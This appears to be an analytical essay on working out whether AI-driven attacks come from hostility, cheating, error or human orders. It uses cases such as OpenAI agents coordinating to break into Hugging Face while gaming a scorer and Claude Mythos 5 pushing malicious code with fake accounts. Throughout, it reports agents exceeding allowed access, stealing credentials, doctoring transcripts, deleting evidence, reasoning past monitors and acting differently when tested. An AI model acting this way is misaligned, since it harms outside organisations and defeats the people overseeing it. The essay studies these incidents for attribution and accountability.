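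OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

The trouble started with impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers had included by accident because it is not always obvious whether a software flaw can be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from this group. Stuck agents looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had one that produced the correct answer to any task.

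The models had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and fail them if they had cheated. From then on, they spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the models attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out there how the scorer worked.

The scorer OpenAI used made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first evening, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

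An investigator with only Hugging Face's evidence would have had little chance of working out the agents' motive. An agent that wants to steal a test's answers and one that wants to study its scorer will open much the same files. Wijk and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had that reasoning from the beginning but got the emphasis wrong in its first announcement. In August it still described looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but added that many agents had kept going because of the scorer.

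There is some reason to trust what the agents wrote to themselves in this case. They were very interested in what the scorer would see of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, and at least one doubted that anybody recorded it. The reasoning is also unflattering. Agents noted that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, and most joined anyway because they thought helping the others was useful. A few refused, including one that wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical".

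This looks like reward hacking on an enormous scale that the agents knew was against the rules, rather than an attempt to gain power over people. But OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might help the group. An agent with worse intentions would collect the same things.

### How independent the investigation was

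OpenAI decided what the outside researchers could look into. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions did not cover whether this behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers did not check OpenAI's own investigation or see its technical report before it came out.

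The cut-off date matters most for judging what the agents were aiming at, because between 13 and 19 July agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Anyone worried about AI systems that seek power would want to read the transcripts from that week first, but the only published account of it is OpenAI's.

OpenAI could also remove anything from the researchers' report that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, and they paraphrased some of the agents' reasoning because the company limited how much they could quote. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their drafting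 and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The researchers also could not rerun the prototype to see whether it would behave the same way. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident as a precaution, and told them that its own staff could not use it.

Many of the transcripts were also millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the researchers had AI agents read most of the material and picked out passages to check by hand. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this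 was deceptive. The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The agents had altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which the researchers believe was meant to deceive the scorer, not people. Every alteration the researchers found was a small and obvious test, but they point out that a more skilful one would have been harder to find. Many transcripts also had short gaps. The researchers still estimate that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board.

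Their main finding is probably still right despite these problems. It rests on hundreds of agents whose reasoning, messages and actions fit together, which a few doctored records would not produce. It also reflects worse on OpenAI than the original story did, because it shows agents working together for days to deceive the company's own test. But the investigation can't rule out that a few agents had a different aim, or that agents had one during the week it did not cover. If a line worker at the grid company in the earlier example received a report like this about the agent that cut the power, they would be relying on researchers who got their records from the agent's maker and used one of the suspected models to read them.

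### Without the confession

The source of the intrusion was firmly established within ten days because OpenAI had kept records, investigated an alarm and then admitted that its models were responsible. In the Sony case, the public waited almost four years for detailed evidence.

If OpenAI had noticed nothing or kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have known that an agent had attacked it, and the server name would have given the police a reason to question OpenAI. But the police could not have determined from the name whether the culprit was a model, an employee or an outsider who had first broken into OpenAI's network. A company in that position could have blamed an unknown intruder for misusing its systems, and it would have been difficult to contradict because it held the logs.

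Outsiders eventually found evidence of their own. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, is by a group that included the staff of Parse, a start-up. They had learned two weeks earlier that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into this, they found fragments of the agents' code on a public link-shortening site and pieced together more than 80,000 items. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings, but it had not known about this collection, which had been public for more than two months.

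The attack left a trail that did not depend on OpenAI's honesty, but finding it took luck, and the people who found it already knew whose agents they were looking for. Swarm traces reports that the agents tried to delete evidence of what they had done, and that one of them labelled a haul of credentials and server resources "LOOT". Most people who saw only this trail would conclude that the attackers were thieves, and few would guess that the agents were concerned about their scores.

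The intrusion would have been far harder to trace if nobody identifiable had been running the model. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon be about as capable. An anonymous person could run such a model on rented computers and lose control of it, or use it deliberately and deny doing so. There would have been no security team to receive an alarm on 19 July and no second company to compare credentials with. Hugging Face would have had only its own log and whatever it could recover from the server that the agents used as a base. The agents' private reasoning, which was the best available evidence of their aim, might have been lost when the rental ended.

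Identifying a downloadable model would lead investigators only to the developer that had released it, not to whoever was running it. Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model used in the Hugging Face intrusion had been a Chinese company's, and thought this would have caused an international crisis. Some of the most capable downloadable models, including GLM-5.2, are Chinese, and an American could run one on a rented server in Virginia. The officials in the RAND exercise would then have known that the model was Chinese but not who was operating it. Workers who wanted to stop helping the agents would not have known which data centre to walk out of.

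## How to tell hostility from error, cheating or obedience

Once investigators know which AI system carried out an attack, they still have to find out whether a person ordered it and what it was for. Some attacks that look hostile result from error or cheating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the real internet. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that tried to get into the institute's own testing systems from an outside server and set off a security alert. The model was trying to cheat on a task that a different setup mistake had made impossible.

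In those cases the investigators had the instructions and the logs. An agent's behaviour is much harder to explain when only an anonymous stranger has them.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the submission, which was clearly AI-generated. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In his Shamblog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and as the first case of its kind of misaligned AI "in the wild".

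But an annoyed person could have got the same result by typing one sentence to the agent. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt, the instructions a person had given it.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, was more suspicious. On 15 February he asked on the Internet Governance Project's website whether a person had set up the agent's accounts, prompted it to submit code, or told it to react angrily to a rejection. He wrote as though an AI laboratory had staged the episode, and asked what connection Shambaugh had with Anthropic.

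The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The article also reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. Nothing in this account involves a laboratory. Mueller was right to ask about a human behind the agent, but the denial is weak evidence, because an operator who had ordered the attack would have said the same.

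Little evidence remains to check it against. Shambaugh pointed out, in a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator has since deleted the virtual machine and the server. Any prompts and logs stored there would have been the best evidence on the control question.

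The operator's story is plausible, since an agent trying to get code accepted might attack the person blocking it without being told to. But the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and didn't explain why. Someone who lets an agent keep running after an attack has some control over it, even if they never asked for the attack.

### The case against reading motives into behaviour

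*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UK AISI, makes a sceptical argument about AI motives. It compares research on *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which researchers took as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded every session, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim may only have learned that signing frantically for oranges or tickles brought them sooner.

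Summerfield and colleagues argue that people readily attribute beliefs and desires to anything that behaves a little like a person. Researchers who already worry about rogue AI are especially likely to do so, they say, and many of the studies come from a small group of people who know one another. This warning about bias is fair, but it also applies to AI companies, which have strong reasons to find that their models are not hostile.

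The next premise is that much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the site TaskRabbit would solve a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeat it seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues compare a single episode to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out. Nobody can tell whether the player cheated or made an honest mistake without seeing whether it keeps happening.

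They also find that studies often lack a control condition, a comparison that would reveal a more ordinary explanation. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers and they did, which shows mainly that models follow instructions. A study of models that cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacking, although the model may have just played badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the chess study's stronger result, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board positions in 74 per cent of games.

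Summerfield and colleagues complain mainly that nobody has said clearly what would count as scheming. Researchers may tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, and then report that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend, since nobody would be alarmed if it wavered in the same way. They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", because these assume a mind with settled intentions, whereas a model that acts hostile may only be playing a role.

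They conclude that the studies could not support strong claims either way. They don't say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

Mueller's argument needs the stronger premise that signs of autonomy vanish once researchers disclose exactly what they told the model. He believes that laboratories set up experiments to find alarming behaviour, often by giving a model conflicting objectives, because alarming results bring money and headlines. Some research does select for dramatic results. In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered prizes for examples of agents misbehaving, and "viral potential" was one of the criteria. They received 295 entries and rewarded nine. They acknowledge that contributors could keep adjusting a scenario until the agent misbehaved, and that they did not test variations of the prompts.

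Yet one of the winning entries is hard to explain by its instructions. The prompt told an agent to solve a puzzle by hand, without writing a program. The agent wrote one anyway, and when the game detected this, the agent tried, without being asked, to delete the file that recorded the cheating. This was also plainly cheating, with no sign that the agent had any goal beyond solving the puzzle.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the danger of scheming does not justify accepting weaker evidence for it, because the importance of a conclusion should not affect how anyone weighs the evidence. That is right about belief, though people also sensibly take precautions against things they consider unlikely. Incidents that nobody staged, such as the one at Hugging Face, are a better reply to the sceptics than the argument from danger, although Mueller could still ask to see OpenAI's exact instructions.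 In another incident the same month, UK AISI researchers carried out many of the checks that their colleagues had called for.

### What investigators learned about Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted text meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in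 AISI’s incident* (2026).

The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, the attack was an honest error. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate trials, they asked it about the maintainer directly.

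An honest mistake about the maintainer can't explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with sixteen additions. When the researchers also inserted a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

The investigators needed the model's written reasoning, but it was also misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 clearly bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers to that question, Mythos 5 cited a file called CLAUDE.md in the project, although human programmers often keep such a file for their AI assistants. In 12 per cent, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026. All the bad arguments supported the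 conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but admit that this is difficult to establish.

Reasoning of this kind can get past a monitor that reads it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable.

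A model may also leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by UK AISI, says that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving out content that researchers ask them to omit, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A short plan could therefore stay hidden more easily than a campaign lasting days.

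### Changing the situation and running it again

Since a model's own account of its behaviour may be unreliable, investigators can change one feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. They could simulate the evening of the invented blackout with and without technicians due to replace the grid agent. If the agent cut the power only when the technicians were coming, a faulty sensor would be a poor explanation.

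Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers varied whether the work would change the model itself or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. They found no sabotage. An AI grader had flagged some attempts, but people reviewed a selection of these and found that all were false alarms, so an investigator who relied on the grader would have made false accusations. Souly and colleagues also warn that an investigator could miss real sabotage, because a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

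Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, most of them several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The rate was 1 per cent or less for the other four. So the attack on the maintainer can't be dismissed as a one-off. But a high rate doesn't establish a motive, because a model that misreads a situation may misread it the same way most of the time.

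When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The other models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasons suggest that it might have if the exercise had been easier. Judged by success rate alone, it would have looked as safe as a model that objected to the attack.

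*Interpretability* means reading a model's internal states, so it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives hardly any indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

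This is probably the hardest kind of evidence for a model to fake, but people still have to interpret it. An internal sign that a model recognises a test doesn't show that it wants power. Outsiders can look for signs of either only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly notice that experiments on their motives are tests. In the study by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases, or 36.3 per cent when it could reason in writing first. The figures for an early version of Opus 4.5 were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. By December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. The tests differed, so the figures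 don't show a trend, but 96 per cent leaves very few cases in which the model might have thought nobody was checking its conduct.

A model that suspects it is being tested can look better than it is. In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs. The newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, wrote this much more often. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

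A model that doubts whether its surroundings are real may also look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have held back if it had thought it was dealing with a real person. But Mythos 5 had called a real maintainer simulated, so a model's claim that it thought its victim was fake is a weak excuse.

A hostile model that can detect when it is being tested is the worrying case for the refusal argument. It would behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and the better it was at detecting tests, the weaker its clean record would be as evidence that it wasn't hostile. A real incident is stronger evidence in this respect because nobody staged it. But investigators can't repeat it, and if they simulate it to work out what it meant, the model may detect the simulation too.

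### Three explanations for one break-in

Suppose an AI agent being scored on a test breaks into an outside company's servers. From past cases, investigators estimate a 90 per cent chance that it was cheating to raise its score, an 8 per cent chance that a hidden human operator ordered the break-in, and a 2 per cent chance that the AI is hostile. These numbers are invented, and they leave out honest error for simplicity.

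To update the probabilities, the investigators multiply each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true. They then divide each product by the sum of all three, so that the results add up to 100 per cent. If the break-in was equally likely under all three explanations, the probabilities stay at 90, 8 and 2 per cent, so the break-in is not evidence of hostility, even if it is shocking.

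Now the investigators learn that the agent stayed on the servers after its score was secure. A cheat has little reason to stay, so they put the chance of its staying at 2 per cent if it was cheating, 30 per cent if it was obeying an operator and 60 per cent if it was hostile.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of continued activity | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating for a score | 90% | 2% | 1.8% | 33% |
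| Hidden human operator | 8% | 30% | 2.4% | 44% |
| Hostile AI | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 22% |

The probability of hostility has risen elevenfold, but a human operator is now the most likely explanation. Continued activity is 30 times as likely from a hostile AI as from a cheat, but only twice as likely from a hostile AI as from an agent under orders. These figures are *likelihood ratios*, which measure how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The second ratio is low because a thief or a spy might tell an agent to stay hidden, collect passwords and copy itself to other machines, which people would also expect a hostile AI to do by itself. The operator explanation therefore fits most of the alarming evidence nearly as well as hostility does, and it began four times as likely.

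A full record of the agent's instructions would help much more to distinguish hostility from obedience. Suppose investigators obtain one and find no order to break in or to stay. They might put the chance of this at 90 per cent if the agent was cheating or hostile, and at 5 per cent if an operator gave the order, since the operator could have tampered with the record. The probabilities become about 57 per cent for cheating, 4 per cent for an operator's order and 38 per cent for a hostile AI. Hostility becomes more likely mainly because obedience has almost been ruled out. In the Shambaugh case, this record disappeared with the operator's server.

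If an agent worked against its own operator, that would also be evidence that it wasn't following orders. It might, for example, ignore a command to stop or move to a machine the operator didn't know about. But an operator could stage a loss of control to escape blame.

The result also depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure for cheating, which assumes that the agent knew its score was secure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had correct answers within hours but carried on for days because they feared a check that did not exist. To an outsider, the later activity would have seemed to serve no purpose in the test. If the investigators allow for such mistakes and put the chance at 20 per cent instead of 2, the probability of cheating becomes 83 per cent, that of an operator being responsible 11 per cent, and that of a hostile AI less than 6 per cent. Two careful people could therefore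 read the same logs and reach estimates of hostility that differ fourfold, because they disagree about what a cheating agent might have believed.

### Whether the aim has to be known

Some decisions don't depend on what an AI system was trying to do. UK AISI argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Likewise, a company whose servers are under attack should cut off the intruder before investigating motives. Mueller would go further and rename AI safety research "software liability" research, which would study how particular products cause harm and who should pay for it. That would address much ordinary damage without anyone having to decide what a machine wants.

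A system's aim matters more when people decide what to do next, because it helps them predict what the system will do. Summerfield and colleagues agree with the objection that a model capable of scheming is a risk whatever its tendencies, but they consider the risk to be of a different order if the model is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do. Mythos 5 is partly compliant, since an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. That is a large effect, but a system with access to other people's computers would need to comply far more reliably.

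Workers can refuse to work for a dangerous AI without knowing why it is dangerous, but they need to know why before they go back. If the AI is hostile, retraining might only teach it to behave well when it is being tested. If a person gave the order, that person could rent another agent the next day, so boycotting the first one would achieve little. In each case, the developer would probably announce that it had fixed the problem and that the new version had passed its tests. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises, but UK AISI can't yet say whether they are safer or just better at recognising a test.

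## How blame moves from the machine to people, and back

Few people wait for repeated simulations before they blame someone. Within two days of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, experts were arguing in the press about whether to blame the models or the company, even though most of them agreed about which computers had attacked which.

The dispute seems to matter for mass refusal because someone who blames OpenAI's managers rather than its models apparently has no reason to stop working for the models. Whether that follows depends on which people they blame.

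### The case against "rogue AI"

*Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story published on 23 July, quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam. Cools objected that describing the agents as acting on their own treats them too much like people and takes some of the blame off OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, adding that the AI had followed specific instructions in its prompt.

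He was right about the safeguards. His claim about the instructions now looks weaker, because the instructions covered only a practice target. In the same story, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the AI did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". He compared the test to locking a student in a room with orders to be as bad as possible, leaving for the weekend, and coming back to find the student gone. The comparison supports Cools's view as much as Shea-Blymyer's, because the student chose where to go, but somebody else gave the order and left the student unsupervised.

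In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, which is based on a report they published through Princeton University, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigations should start with what managers decided. Starting with why a model misbehaved, they say, risks helping the company defend itself, because it presents the incident as something new that nobody could have expected. They propose replacing "misalignment" with "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held to account. The choice of words already had practical consequences when they wrote in November, because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident.

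They also make a stronger claim, that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions and reflect no intent of the machine's own. Their case doesn't need this claim, because managers who disregard warnings are at fault whether or not the agents have intentions. It is also hard to reconcile with the agents' behaviour. A few agents refused to join the attack, and nobody at OpenAI decided that the others should spend days trying to get past a check that did not exist. People's decisions about training probably produced that tendency by accident, which is different from choosing it.

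### What OpenAI saw between May and July

The best evidence against OpenAI's managers comes from the company's own technical report. The trouble began in Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's internal network that agents could fetch software from. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried to get to the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. Others found such notes and replied, and these exchanges grew into a message board.

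By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and going online where it wasn't allowed to, but the training continued.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan that hackers use to look for open network connections they could get in through. The staff who responded traced it to the ExploitGym test and to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI later found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June.

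The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. This time investigators found an account the agents had created for themselves, along with plug-ins that let them run commands. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had a new message board, with messages written in folder names, and were fetching pages from the internet again.

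Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues describe the May warning as ignored and the June alert as overridden. They also point out that OpenAI was slow to stop after it confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July. It did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and it found the last active copy on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning they count.

It is a little unfair to say OpenAI ignored the warnings, since it rebuilt the service, but the rebuilding also shows how the warnings failed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although one team had seen it in May and the June responders had traced it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

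*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes New York Times reporting that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees are anonymous, and their warning was about monitoring in general. It is still more damaging than the missed alerts, because executives could have acted on it without understanding a message board.

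The June responders are an awkward case for the refusal argument because they knew the source of the port sweep, could have recommended stopping the test, and worked for the company running it. A network scan is roughly what anyone would expect from an AI taking a hacking test, and the responders don't seem to have decided that the agents were harmless in general.

### Responsible for something it could not control

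The columnist Casey Newton argues that a company can be to blame for models it doesn't fully control. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he writes that OpenAI left its models unattended for days and they broke into another company. Nobody had programmed them to do that, but they are trained to reach objectives and go to increasing lengths to reach them. Newton used to resist human-sounding descriptions of AI because they risk absolving the people who build it, and he still thinks the risk is real. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

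Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* gives reasons to blame both the models and people. Several models have attacked real targets without anyone asking them to, and in many of those cases people had switched off the models' usual safeguards.

In ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares AI systems to a tiger. He says that an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it, though he isn't sure the comparison quite fits today's models. If the comparison holds, the agents' autonomy counts against OpenAI, because people expect more care from the owner of a tiger than from the owner of a lawnmower since the tiger goes where it likes. Autonomy would excuse the company only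 if it could not have known that its agents might behave this way, and that is hard to argue for anything that happened after 26 May.

### The publicity-stunt theory

Other critics thought OpenAI was showing off. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a well-known security researcher, who called the company's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, found the story a little too convenient, because it let OpenAI display a frighteningly capable model while appearing responsible and gave Hugging Face a chance to promote open AI models.

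Neither of them claimed that the break-in was invented. Hutchins thought the real story was that OpenAI had recklessly run models with fewer safeguards and too little monitoring in a leaky test environment. The suspicion was cruder on social media, where a Bluesky user told Newton that his post about agents leaving notes for one another was basically a marketing pitch. Newton calls this ridiculous because the agents attacked one of OpenAI's partners and the company didn't notice for days. He doubts any advertising value outweighs the risk of having a model the company can't control.

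The affair was also expensive and risky for OpenAI, which is some evidence against a hoax. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of graphics-processor time, valued by experts at $4 million to $15 million, on its investigation. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know whether they could trust it to operate responsibly. But the computing time may have come from its existing research budget, and a company can misjudge how a stunt will go. Hugging Face also went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved, which is better evidence against a hoax.

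Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it was not a PR stunt"), argues that cynical readings distract people from taking the risks of AI seriously. He quotes a post on X about how readily some people believe a story that sounds jaded enough. The PR-stunt theory also matters more for refusal than the quarrel over the word "rogue". Someone who says "OpenAI's managers did this" still accepts that something dangerous happened, while someone who says it was marketing sees no dangerous AI to refuse to work for, only perhaps a dishonest employer.

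### Other places for the blame to go

A company can pass the blame down to an employee. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions at about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May. It didn't name the person, but promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without a review. The explanation is plausible, because a chatbot that raises the same subject whatever the question has probably been told to. But it moved the question of blame from the company to an unnamed person, and outsiders had no logs to check it against.

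The person nearest the machine is especially exposed to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her comparison a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was in control. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was clearly careless, but so were the people who designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself.

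People also blame foreign states, sometimes correctly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic blamed the group, which had chosen the targets. If an AI had chosen the targets itself and left evidence pointing to the same group, investigators would have had a familiar culprit to blame.

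Blame also moves from people onto machines. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post denied ordering the attack, which left the agent as the only culprit. In a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot, which had given a grieving passenger wrong advice about a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

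Some people pose as AIs. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and some of its posts alarmed readers because the agents seemed to be discussing how to hide from humans. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script, so a person could have written the most sinister posts. Readers who know this have a reason to dismiss later ones too, including any that an AI writes unprompted.

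### How people divide blame in experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated how much each was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. The two ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame both fully. Different groups read different versions of the story, and their average ratings were as follows.

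| Version of the story | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks the AI for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks to get money | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the person to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks the person for money, and the person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

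People evidently care about who was in control. Participants put most of the blame on the person when the person ordered the hacking, and on the AI when the AI chose it. But they blamed an AI that was seeking power no more than one that had picked a criminal way to carry out an innocent request, even though the story told them which it was. The first is close to a hostile AI, the second is closer to an agent that cheats on a task, and investigators go to great trouble to tell them apart. Each participant saw only one version of the story. Comparing both might have drawn out a difference, but the public also sees only one version of a real incident.

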